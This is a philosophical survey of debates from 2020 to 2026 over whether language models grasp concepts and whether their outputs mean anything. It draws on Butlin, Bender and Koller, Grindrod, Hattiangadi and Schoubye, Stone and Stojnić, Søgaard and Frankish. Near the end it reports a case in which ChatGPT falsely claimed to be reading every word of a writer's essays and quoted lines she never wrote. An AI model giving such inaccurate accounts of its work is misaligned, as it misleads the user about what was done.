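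Mark Greenberg thinks philosophers have been too quick to treat deference as the solution. In *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (2007), he gives examples of people who seem to have a concept without mastering it or deferring to anyone. When Isaac Newton developed the calculus, he had many correct thoughts about limits, though his attempts to explain them were confused. Nobody understood limits better, so he had no expert to defer to. Judges who had never heard of economics sometimes reasoned in terms of what we would call expected utility. A former student may forget part of what she once knew about a concept without noticing, and so have no reason to ask anyone.

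Greenberg also argues that, even when people do defer to experts, deferring does not give them the disposition that the leading theories require for having a concept. On those theories, a thinker must be disposed to use the concept correctly, either by applying it to the right things or by drawing the right inferences. Suppose that one person can recognise jazz and another cannot, but accepts the first person's corrections. Accepting corrections does not enable the learner to recognise jazz. The expert may be absent, may not bother to comment, or may be tired and make a mistake. Most of the time the learner still relies on his own poor understanding of the word.

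What counts as deferring is unclear. Greenberg describes a range of candidates. At one end, a speaker merely belongs to a community and doesn't insist on a deviant use. Others require that the speaker intend to mean what the experts mean, or tend to revise their use when they notice a difference. None of these guarantees the dispositions that the leading theories require.

Greenberg proposes that having a concept is, at least in part, being responsible to a standard that goes with it, whether or not one is disposed to meet that standard. Burge's patient is responsible to the standard for "arthritis", so his claim about his thigh is an error. A community is one source of such standards, but Greenberg thinks there are others, which is how Newton could be responsible to a standard that nobody had yet worked out. The proposal would let a system have a concept that it uses badly. It also requires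 an account of what makes a system responsible to a standard, since some systems, such as a broken barometer, presumably are not.

Wikforss is more doubtful about the phenomenon itself. In a 2017 survey of the debate, she distinguishes being unable to explain a concept properly from not being fully competent with it. She finds it plausible that people have concepts they cannot explain. Most of us, for example, use "chair" without difficulty but would struggle to define it. She is less convinced that deference can give someone a concept they are not competent to use. Defenders of this idea need to explain how deference does this. The idea also conflicts with one purpose of talking about concepts, which is to capture how things look from the thinker's point of view. When the patient worries about his thigh, the doctor's definition of arthritis doesn't explain why he is worried.

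Wikforss's distinction matters for language models because their strengths are nearly the reverse of what she finds plausible. A model can often explain heat well, but a text-only model can detect heat or respond to it only through words.

Abath tries to avoid talk of incomplete understanding. He proposes that having the concept of arthritis amounts to knowing what arthritis is, which comes in degrees. Burge's patient knows in part what arthritis is, because some of his answers to that question are true and one is false. Someone whose answers are all true knows it better. By this measure, a text-only system that answers every question about arthritis correctly would know what arthritis is better than a patient who has had it for years, provided that its answers express knowledge. Any shallowness in the system's grasp would have to come from something other than false answers.

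### Butlin's triage chatbot

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin applied this debate to machines in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*. He compares the language model GPT-3 with an imagined chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Both deal with the world only through text. Butlin argues that the chatbot could have concepts such as skin, rash and red, but that GPT-3 could not.

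Butlin's argument rests on the view that a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. A part's function comes from what the whole system is for. A triage chatbot is meant to work out what is wrong with patients. If a patient has a red patch on her calf, the chatbot will tend to give better advice if some part of it registers the patch, and worse advice if that part registers something false. Butlin therefore expects that part to represent her skin. GPT-3 is meant to produce likely continuations of text, which requires information about which words appear and which tend to follow, so he thinks it represents the word "skin" but not skin itself.

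GPT-3 also answered about 64 per cent of the questions on a trivia test correctly, which might suggest that it represents facts about the world. If it answers that Richard I was king of England before John, that may be because it represents who succeeded whom. Butlin prefers the explanation that it represents which sentences are common, partly because GPT-3 can be expected to repeat common misconceptions too. Repeating misconceptions is weak evidence for this explanation, because people also repeat the misconceptions they grow up with, and they are usually mistaken about the world rather than about which sentences are common.

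Butlin argues that what a system's parts represent depends on the purposes that shaped the system, and that GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. People can use GPT-3 to ask about rashes, but this does not change what its parts represent. Similarly, someone may open a tin of paint with a screwdriver, but that use did not influence the screwdriver's design.

The argument is less decisive than it looks, even for a base model. Butlin accepts that parts of a system carry information about whatever helps the whole succeed, and carrying information about kings or skin might help a model predict what people write about them. Millière and Buckner point out that the training objective does not determine how a model meets it. The argument applies even less clearly to post-trained models. If raters gave higher scores to accurate advice about scalds, some parts of the model may now have the function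 of carrying information about scalds. But raters usually see only text, so training may instead have favoured advice that sounds accurate.

Butlin also asks whether a chatbot's representations could be concepts, which a thinker must be able to recombine. On a stricter version of this requirement, the chatbot must form new combinations without an input that prompts them. Butlin thinks a good triage chatbot would have to meet even this version. If a patient mentions a rash, the chatbot might consider shingles, which the patient has not mentioned, and choose its next questions to test that idea.

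The chatbot lacks perception. It has never seen a rash or had a headache, and Butlin notes that Putnam himself argued in 1981 that chatbots could not use human language meaningfully, because they lack direct enough contact with things. Butlin replies, drawing on earlier work by Putnam and Burge, that if people can get concepts from other speakers despite a poor understanding of the things themselves, a chatbot might get them the same way.

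Butlin thinks the clearest sign that a system defers is that it is disposed to adjust its use of a word to match how experts use it. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that she has a rash after someone drew on her arm with a marker pen. The chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, so it calls the drawing a tattoo, and she corrects it. If it then changes how it uses the word, Butlin thinks we have reason to say that it has the concept of a tattoo by deferring to people. He expects chatbots to make such adjustments because one that used words in its own way would do its job badly.

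Some philosophers explain shared concepts without appealing to deference, and Butlin argues that chatbots would share concepts on their accounts too. On one account, people share a concept when they take for granted that a word means the same for all of them. Butlin acquired a concept of prairie-style architecture this way, just by learning that a style of that name exists. On another account, a concept gets its content from the thing it reliably tracks, even if it does so through other people. Someone who cannot identify a curlew's call can still keep track of curlews if a friend mentions one whenever she hears it. A chatbot could likewise keep track of headaches through patients who report them.

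The curlew comparison leaves a difficulty like that of the frog that responds to both flies and bees. A state that becomes active whenever a patient types "I have a headache" tracks reports of headaches at least as well as it tracks headaches, and a patient who lies reports a headache without having one. Butlin can appeal to the chatbot's function. It is supposed to treat headaches, so a false report leads it into error, whereas a device for counting reports would be correct to count that one.

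Butlin recognises that the chatbot's understanding would be unusual, because it would combine excellent textbook knowledge with no experience of pain or anything like it. He calls this the reverse of the usual human case. But he denies that such gaps in experience prevent understanding. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, wrote books in English, and it is far from clear that she could not understand "red". The athlete Zion Clark was born without legs and can certainly understand a sentence about someone kicking a penalty.

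There may be a concept of red that only people who have seen red can have. Butlin draws on Ball, who denies that such concepts exist, and on the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Even if Mary lacks a concept that other people have, she must express some concept when she uses "red" in her work. Butlin thinks this concept would be enough for her to understand that rashes are typically red, and thinks a chatbot could have it too.

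### Could a system half understand everything?

Keller and Clark lacked some kinds of experience but had many others. Burge's patient lacks much less experience than they did. He has felt pain and bent his fingers, and he knows where his thigh is. When the doctor corrects him, he understands the correction and knows what to do about it. His case shows that a person can have a poor grasp of one concept and a good grasp of many related ones, but it doesn't show that anyone could have a poor grasp of all of them.

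Suppose that the patient knew "joint" only from books. We could still say what his beliefs are about, since he would know the aches in his wrists. Now suppose that he also knew "ache", "wrist" and every other word he uses only from books. He would then have only other words to tell arthritis from anything else, even though each step towards this point may look harmless because other people understand each word. Harnad's zebra example has the same limitation, since the description seems not to help someone who knows horses and stripes only from further descriptions.

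Deferring may itself require concepts that a thinker did not get by deferring. The patient takes "arthritis" to be a word that other people use, thinks the doctor knows more about arthritis than he does, and means to talk about the same disease. *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* holds that outside factors like these have authority over what we mean because we implicitly take them to matter. If the patient grasped "word", "knows more" and "the same disease" only by deferring, he would need still other concepts to defer about those, so a system that had to defer about everything could never start.

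One can instead deny that deferring requires any thoughts about experts. A toddler who calls a cat "doggie" and accepts a correction probably has no concept of an expert. Greenberg thinks that our ordinary practice of attributing beliefs may require only that a person belong to a community and not cling to a deviant use of a word. Sellars's bees need no thoughts about their dance either. If a disposition to accept corrections is enough, the regress never starts. Putnam's division of labour also allows for a speaker who can recognise nothing. The word "gold" depends on some speakers being able to recognise gold, but they can still do so when another member of the community cannot.

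A text-only system need not have a shallow grasp of everything. Text contains sentences, quotations and contradictions, so a system that reads text encounters examples of them directly. Understanding "and" may largely be a matter of making the right inferences, which a system can do in text. These concepts also help the system defer to others, since a correction in a chat is a sentence that conflicts with an earlier one. On this view, the system does resemble Burge's patient, because it has a good grasp of language and logic even though its grasp of heat is poor.

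The comparison still fails, because the patient's good grasp of joints and pain connects him to the kind of thing that arthritis is. A grasp of contradiction lets a system recognise that "the tea is hot" and "the tea is cold" conflict, but it does not connect either sentence to tea. Other speakers would have to supply the system's whole connection, whereas they only have to correct one that the patient already has.

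A disposition to accept corrections also seems too weak to give a system a concept. A phone keyboard adjusts its suggestions when its owner rejects them, and it may learn to suggest "arthritis" where the word belongs, but nobody concludes that it has beliefs about arthritis. Butlin can explain this, because the keyboard's function is to predict what someone will type, which doesn't concern joints. But his argument then depends mostly on function rather than deference. Deference can help a triage chatbot share its patients' concept of a rash only if some part of the chatbot already has the function of tracking the condition of their skin.

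## Whether a text-trained model's words express concepts at all, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, philosophers and linguists have argued over whether a language model's replies mean anything. The replies look like English, but so does the word "arthritis" when a phone keyboard suggests it, and the keyboard has no beliefs about joints. Still, an owner who taps the word has written about a disease. The answer matters to anyone who thinks that a model understands heat only linguistically, because that view assumes that the model's words express a concept and that its states are thinly connected to that concept.

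### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It cannot see either island, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. This works for small talk, but one day the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks. The octopus has no useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

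Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of text. They define meaning as a relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent (what the speaker wants to get across). Text supplies the forms but not the intents. They argue that a system trained only on forms cannot learn how forms relate to intents, so no language model can learn meaning. Their argument is narrower than Searle's Chinese Room, which applies to every program, whatever its training.

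The octopus fails because it has had no contact with bears, whereas under the definition, a language model fails because it has no access to what people intend. The story also depends on how little the octopus has overheard. Language models train on trillions of words, including many about bears, and can usually give sensible advice to someone facing one. Bender and Koller could answer that advice produced from form alone is still only form. But then the bear example no longer supports their conclusion, which rests entirely on the claim that meaning is a relation to an intent.

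### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus story assumes words get their meaning from the things they refer to. They give counterexamples. Nobody can point to justice, and a perpetual motion machine could not exist. There is no king of San Francisco, yet we can work out that he would live in the Presidio. Even the meaning of "postage stamp", which refers to real objects, doesn't seem to depend on what those objects are like, since a country could make its stamps out of glass and intelligent ants might use a scent. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

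According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word lies in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill take an example from Block, the equation f = m·a. It relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining them, and most people who use it could say little more about what a force ultimately is. If meaning works this way, nobody can show that a system lacks it by pointing to its training data or objective. One has to examine how the system's internal states relate to one another.

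Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach these relations because human concepts shaped the text. They compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produces that movement. They also cite work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text had recovered important parts of how colours are arranged by similarity.

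These examples show that meaning is more than reference, but they don't show that a word like "hot" could have meaning without it. A person's concept of heat is connected to scalds and to pulling a hand away, as well as to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, and treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They expect that perception and action would enrich a model's concepts. People's concept of water became richer when they discovered that water is H₂O, but the word already had meaning before then.

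This comes close to the idea of a shallow grasp, but it doesn't explain how many connections a state needs to be about heat rather than something else. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that inferences alone don't determine what a word refers to. People on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth draw the same inferences about "water" but refer to different liquids.

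### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that what a word refers to depends partly on its history. Suppose your friend Luke texts you, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke's claim is false, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even if Luke has never heard anything else about him. If ants happened to walk a path that spelled out the same sentence, they would have said nothing. The difference is that Luke got the name from people who used it for Peano. The text that a language model trains on also has this history, so Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that the model's "Peano" can refer to Peano too.

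One objection is that a speaker must also intend to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must require little, because many people use names successfully without ever having thought about reference or speech communities. A child may have only an implicit sense of using words as other people do. They see no clear argument that a model can or can't have even that much.

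Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the account covers only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". "Democracy" has a history too, but it is hard to say what object that history leads back to. "Here" picks out the speaker's location, and a language model does not seem to have one. They also doubt that the pieces of text a model processes have histories of their own. GPT-4, for example, processes "motionlessness" as "motion" and "lessness".

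They then imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think its output would obviously be of no philosophical interest, however fluent. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the trails have no history of use, so the model's words would refer to nothing.

Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call "Peano taught in Bologna" false when a model produces it. They worry that if the name refers to nobody, the sentence is false only under human readers' interpretations. Yet they also hold that people, rather than words, refer to things, and that a model's sentences can be true or false only in relation to human judgements, which seems to bring back the same problem.

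*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* challenges the idea that a model inherits anything from the history of its training text. The essay compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which doesn't depend on what the books claim. This comparison understates what training does, because what a model writes after "Peano" depends heavily on what people have written about him. The essay still concludes that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to produce true ones. A thermostat's display can show the correct temperature in the same way, though the thermostat has no intentions.

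If so, a model's words have derived intentionality, which comes from the model's designers. Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that designers' intentions extend to a model's particular words. The people who write a bank's form letter decide what its words should convey, but when ChatGPT told a writer to send over "those pieces", apparently meaning her essays, no designer had decided that it should refer to them.

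### Linguistic content without mental content

Most philosophers who asked whether models produce meaningful language had used theories of how mental states get their content. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that theories of how words get their content are more relevant. He also argues that models can meet the conditions of those theories even if they have no mental states with content.

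Grindrod concentrates on theories like Butlin's, which tie a state's content to its function. He agrees with Butlin that pretraining gives a model the function of predicting words, but no function involving the world. If the training text were made of invented words that stood for nothing, the model would presumably predict it just as well. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that training on human feedback could supply the missing function. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage could make the difference, when pretraining is what made the models impressive. This is a weak objection, because a small change can settle what something is for. Marking degrees on a glass tube of alcohol turns it into a thermometer, even though making the tube is most of the labor.

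Grindrod first takes a theory of linguistic content from the British philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans thought that a community shares a body of information about the bearer of each name. Some speakers, whom he called producers, deal with the bearer directly and can recognise it, so they can add to this information. Others, whom he called consumers, only receive it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, because they have stored the information that goes with a name, as they show by answering questions about its bearer and rephrasing their answers when asked.

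This comes close to what a defender of linguistic understanding might want, since consumers use a name with its ordinary meaning while relying on other people to connect it to the world. But a person who is a consumer of "Aristotle" still produces information about her own friends and kitchen, while a text-only model is a consumer of everything. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which bearer of a shared name they mean. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that something else, such as how the conversation continues, might settle which bearer is meant.

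The American philosopher Ruth Millikan requires even less of the speaker. She explains what a word means by asking why people keep reproducing it. People might keep calling soup "hot", for example, because hearers often respond by letting it cool, which benefits both sides. Millikan calls this kind of benefit a stabilizing function. A use of a word can have this function without fulfilling it, just as a warning is still a warning if nobody hears it. On her account, a word's meaning comes from its history of use, whatever the speaker has in mind.

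On Grindrod's reading, a model's "hot" can belong to the same line of descent, because training made the model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use the word, and this helps explain why the model produces it now. No such explanation applies to an ant whose track happens to spell "hot". Grindrod also excludes a bigram model, a program that picks each word based only on the one before it, but that contrast is less clear. A bigram model may write "hot tea" because people have often had reason to mention hot tea, so the function of "hot" plays some part in explaining its output too. The difference seems to be one of degree, and Grindrod doesn't say how large a part the function must play.

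Grindrod concludes that words can have content even if the system that produces them has none, which leaves open whether the model has any mental states. This limits how much the conclusion can support the idea of linguistic understanding, because Grindrod's "linguistic intentionality" belongs to the words on the screen, while linguistic understanding would have to be a state of the model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction between what an AI system observably does and the capacities behind it. They argue that even if a chatbot stays consistent through a long conversation, this does not show that users are right to attribute agency to it.

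### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what words refer to. They deny that these facts are enough. Their argument has two premises:

1. An utterance has a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have those attitudes.

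It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To defend the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window. She takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, and on that interpretation what she said is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though a more natural interpretation was available.

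They argue that the point applies to every word. Any string of letters could have meant something else. Its meaning in English depends on convention, so something must determine which conventions a speaker is following. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but it is about footwear in Canadian English.

The attitudes Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind need not be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita has an implicit intention to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal causes her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think language models lack even implicit intentions. Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens chosen for efficiency rather than meaning. The model then represents "bat" by the same list of numbers, or vector, in a text about caves as in a text about cricket. Networks of the same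 design can also process images or proteins, so they doubt that a model can register that its vectors stand for words.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the network's first step. Grindrod explains that the network then replaces each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, so "bat" gets different vectors near "cave" and near "wicket". Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models generally distinguish word senses in this way. It matters little that a network of the same design could have learned about proteins, because this one learned English. Models may still lack the attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, but showing this would take evidence about what trained models represent.

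Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply to those who think that deference can replace intentions. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor. They add that a general intention to speak as others do would not settle which of several meanings a word has on a given occasion.

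They raise a similar problem for Cappelen and Dever, who propose that a name can refer to whatever is the main source of the information a system associates with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer were the main source of a model's information about the name, then on this proposal a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This objection counts against a rule that gives a name one referent for all occasions. It is weaker if a model's internal states can distinguish one Muhammad from another in context, as they seem to distinguish kinds of bat.

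Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against conceptual role theory using the word "and", which seems to suit the theory best. A competent speaker can infer a sentence joined by "and" from its two parts, and each part from the joined sentence. A model can follow the same pattern, but so can an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, and the circuit doesn't express the concept of conjunction. They say the pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it joins already express something. This reply relies on their earlier conclusion that a model's sentences express nothing, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects that conclusion. Also, far fewer things could share the pattern of a whole language than the circuit's simple pattern, which countless other devices share.

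Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and give the same replies. They infer that models do not respond to meaning. Someone who thinks history determines reference can accept the case but deny the conclusion, since two identical models, like Putnam and his duplicate, could produce the same words with different meanings. The case does show that inspecting a model's weights would not be enough to tell what its words mean.

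Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers that bats can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that interpretation makes the answer relevant and likely to be true. In effect, the reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge from it.

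### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots probably do lack communicative intentions, but they argue from human speech that meaning doesn't require them. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has still said something false and loses the point. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

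Stone and Stojnić instead use psychological models of speech to determine which word a speaker has used. In these models, an idea activates several entries in a person's mental dictionary, and the most active one is selected for speech, even if it is the wrong one. Stone and Stojnić hold that the selected entry determines which word the speaker used, and that the entry's history connects it to the occasion when someone coined the word. "Racket" has one entry for the noise and another for the sports equipment, each with its own history. They argue that a language model acquires something similar, because training separates its representations of "racket" where the word appears near "serve" from those where it appears near "din".

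This account also handles Sita, who presumably selected her entry for the animal. Her case therefore doesn't show that meaning requires an intention beyond selecting a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intention, a concept that causes someone to say a word, is similar to a selected entry. The two differ mainly when people make slips, and there Stone and Stojnić seem to be right, since "rats" said by mistake still means rats.

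Pronouns are harder, because no dictionary entry gives the referent of "him". In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may have poked Phil because of what he did, or she may have poked Stanley as well. Stone and Stojnić think linguistic rules link each way of connecting the clauses to a particular referent. Their evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find it defective, as though "her" had to refer to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense. If speakers' intentions determined the referent, readers should easily be able to interpret "her" as Thatcher.

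Such rules could explain why "it" refers to the user's tea when a model replies "Let it cool". But they don't by themselves determine which place "here" refers to when a model uses the word, so part of Baggio and Murphy's objection remains.

Stone and Stojnić also think that critics of chatbots need the chatbots' words to have meaning. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. The natural complaint is that these statements were false, but meaningless statements cannot be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say instead that the statements are false on the interpretation readers give them. Stone and Stojnić find such descriptions cumbersome. The slips give them a better argument, because something other than readers' interpretations makes the contestant's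 answer about rats false.

A critic might reply that slips come from people who usually mean what they say. Slips would then show that a speaker can do without an intention on one occasion, but not that a speaker could do without intentions altogether. Grindrod reports a suggestion by the philosopher Emma Borg that intentions may have been necessary to establish a linguistic convention, but not each time someone follows it. This would help answer the critic, because people have already established the conventions of English, so a model would not have to.

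Stone and Stojnić's standard is easy to meet. They describe a program that finds passages in existing texts and joins them using simple paraphrases. They say that everyone would agree the program has no mind, but that its sentences would still have their ordinary meanings. They likewise conclude that a chatbot's meaningful output does not imply that the chatbot has intentions, rationality or any other mental state.

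### Kinds of meaning and what has them

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. Inferential semantics concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, for example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns how text relates to the world.

| Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Defended by |
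|---|---|---|
| No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Yes | Yes, because the model's internal map of concepts resembles the world | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Yes | Yes, because of the history of the words | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever |
| Yes | Only in chatbots trained on human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Yes | Yes, through both internal maps and outside causes | Søgaard |

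Søgaard thinks it is odd to deny that models have inferential semantics. Models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to learn relations that help them guess, and they do well on tests of synonymy and of what follows from what. He suspects that Bender and Koller would accept this if pressed, and that they really mean to deny that models have reference.

Søgaard's evidence for reference includes the finding that researchers can build bilingual dictionaries without translated examples, by matching the arrangement of word vectors in one language to that in another. He calls this weak referential semantics because it connects words to another representation rather than to the world. Translation is a weak case because matching "hot" to the French "chaud" only leads from one string of marks to another, as Harnad's dictionary user would say. A match between words and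 representations of images would be more relevant to reference.

Søgaard objects to the view that chatbots' words refer but those of the models they were trained from do not. If training on human feedback happened to leave a model's weights unchanged, the chatbot would be identical to the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot's words would refer. Søgaard considers this absurd. But anyone who accepts Putnam's argument already thinks that identical speakers with different histories can mean different things, so the example is not decisive.

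He also finds it too permissive to rely on the history of words alone. Two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates them with Benny. The first seems to understand the sentence better. This is a good point about understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen asked whether a model's words refer, and both models' words could refer to doors.

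Søgaard's scheme uses "having semantics" to cover producing meaningful words, having meaningful internal states, and understanding words, without separating them. The table therefore has no row for Grindrod or for Stone and Stojnić, who say that a model's words have meaning but don't credit the model with understanding.

Suppose three sources produce the sentence "The tea is too hot to drink." The first is a person who has just burned their tongue. The second is a person who has never felt heat and knows about it only from books and conversation. The third is the program that stitches passages together. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the sentence has its ordinary meaning in all three cases, although the first source understands heat fully, the second perhaps has a shallow grasp of it, and the program understands nothing. We therefore can't tell from the meaning of a language model's reply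 which of the three the model most resembles.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model is more like the program, but that is because they already assume it has no concept of heat that could lead it to say "hot". Whether it has one depends on the model's own states, not on the history of the word or the rules of English.

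## The claim that chatbots only play a conversation game, 2023 to 2024

Frankish presented his argument about chatbots at a workshop in California in May 2023 and published it the following year. He asks whether a chatbot says things for reasons, as people do, and what those reasons could be. He answers that it has a great many beliefs and one desire, to play a kind of conversational game.

He tries to be as generous to language models as possible, so he adopts a shallow theory of attitudes, which doesn't require any inner states that a model might lack. He also thinks the shallow theory suits everyday life. When we say what other people believe, we usually want to make sense of them and predict what they will do, which we can do without a view about their brains.

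The theory treats desires like beliefs, so wanting something means being disposed to respond as one would if one were trying to bring it about. A single response doesn't reveal a single belief, because responses also depend on desires. Someone who thinks rain is coming may go outside to fetch the washing or because they enjoy getting wet. We therefore have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, and Frankish uses Dennett's intentional stance to choose which combinations to ascribe. Freire and colleagues describe the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Frankish instead agrees with Dennett that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour well enough, the system really has the beliefs and desires ascribed to it.

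### The Balzac session

Other ways of predicting a chatbot's behavior are of limited use. Nobody could trace the electrical activity of a network with billions of weights. If we know what its designers built it to do, we can predict that it will reply appropriately, but not what it will say. Frankish compares this to a chatbot that works in a language you cannot read, where you would expect fitting answers but have no idea what they would be.

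To show that ascribing beliefs works better, Frankish questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac, borrowing the wedding from Dennett's Chekhov example. The program answered that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in 1850, in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, it said no, and that he and his bride were both in Berdychiv. It added that the town mattered to Balzac because he deeply loved the woman he married there. Frankish then supposed that Balzac is Sally's favourite author and that she wants to visit the town where her favourite author was married. The program said she should go to Berdychiv.

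Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that the program believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv and had some grasp of what a wedding is, for example that the couple have to be there. We could then predict the gist of the replies but not their exact words, though he points out that the stance is no more precise with animals. If a thirsty animal believes there is water nearby, we can predict that it will go there, but not how fast or by which route.

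Ascribing beliefs to GPT-3.5 does not seem to be the only way to predict its replies. We could also ask what a well-informed person would write and expect the program to imitate that person, which places the belief in an imaginary writer. The two methods give different predictions when the program makes mistakes, and in one of Frankish's own trials it wrongly replied that Balzac was married in Paris. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds that the beliefs of language models depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A belief that lasts for one conversation can still predict the rest of that conversation, and the Balzac session shows no more than that. The session gives weaker support to Frankish's suggestion that ascribing millions of other beliefs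 to GPT-3.5 would have worked equally well.

### What people do with words

Beliefs alone do not move anyone to speak, so Frankish looks for the desires behind a chatbot's replies. He uses a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. If a friend tells a tea drinker, "You should add some cold water," saying that meaningful sentence is a locutionary act. In saying it, she also advises him, which is an illocutionary act, like warning or promising. If she convinces him, she also performs a perlocutionary act. She can advise him just by saying the right words, provided he understands them, but whether she convinces him is partly up to him.

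People usually say things in order to advise, warn or convince someone. Frankish sees no reason to credit a language model with such wishes, even on a shallow theory. Under the intentional stance, we ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, and he cannot see what need a model would satisfy by informing anybody. Humans have needs because they are living things that must sustain themselves and reproduce, and they want to communicate because they cannot meet those needs alone. A language model does not sustain itself or reproduce, and its weights stay the same however a conversation goes. It behaves like a helpful partner because its makers trained it to. Frankish calls his view a default position that strong arguments could overturn.

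It leaves him with the puzzle of why we can predict the model's replies by treating it as a speaker, when he has ruled out every usual reason it could have for speaking.

### The rules of the chat game

Frankish's solution draws on chess computers. We predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it knows the rules and wants to make good moves, though it gets neither enjoyment nor company from playing. The simplest motive to ascribe to it is a desire to play chess. He proposes that language models likewise want to play what he calls the chat game. It has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. The rules are four maxims he borrows from the British philosopher Paul Grice.

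| Maxim | What it requires | A reply about hot tea that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Giving the right amount of information | A history of the teacup, followed by the advice |
| Quality | Being truthful or having good evidence | "Tea cools faster with a lid on" |
| Relation | Being relevant | A recipe for scones |
| Manner | Being clear | "Effect a diminution of the beverage's thermal state" |

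A user can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for a story, which relaxes the maxim of quality, or for verse, which changes the maxim of manner. The model learns to imitate patterns in human conversations rather than being programmed with the maxims, and it sometimes breaks them. Similarly, a network trained on millions of chess games by players of all levels would play fairly well but occasionally make an illegal move.

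On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the chat game and believed that naming Berdychiv was an appropriate move. It believed this because it also believed that Balzac was married there and that the information was relevant. Frankish considers the alternative that the model wants to predict the next word. To predict the model's behavior that way, we would have to ascribe very detailed beliefs about sequences of words to it, which would give us little advantage over knowing how it was designed.

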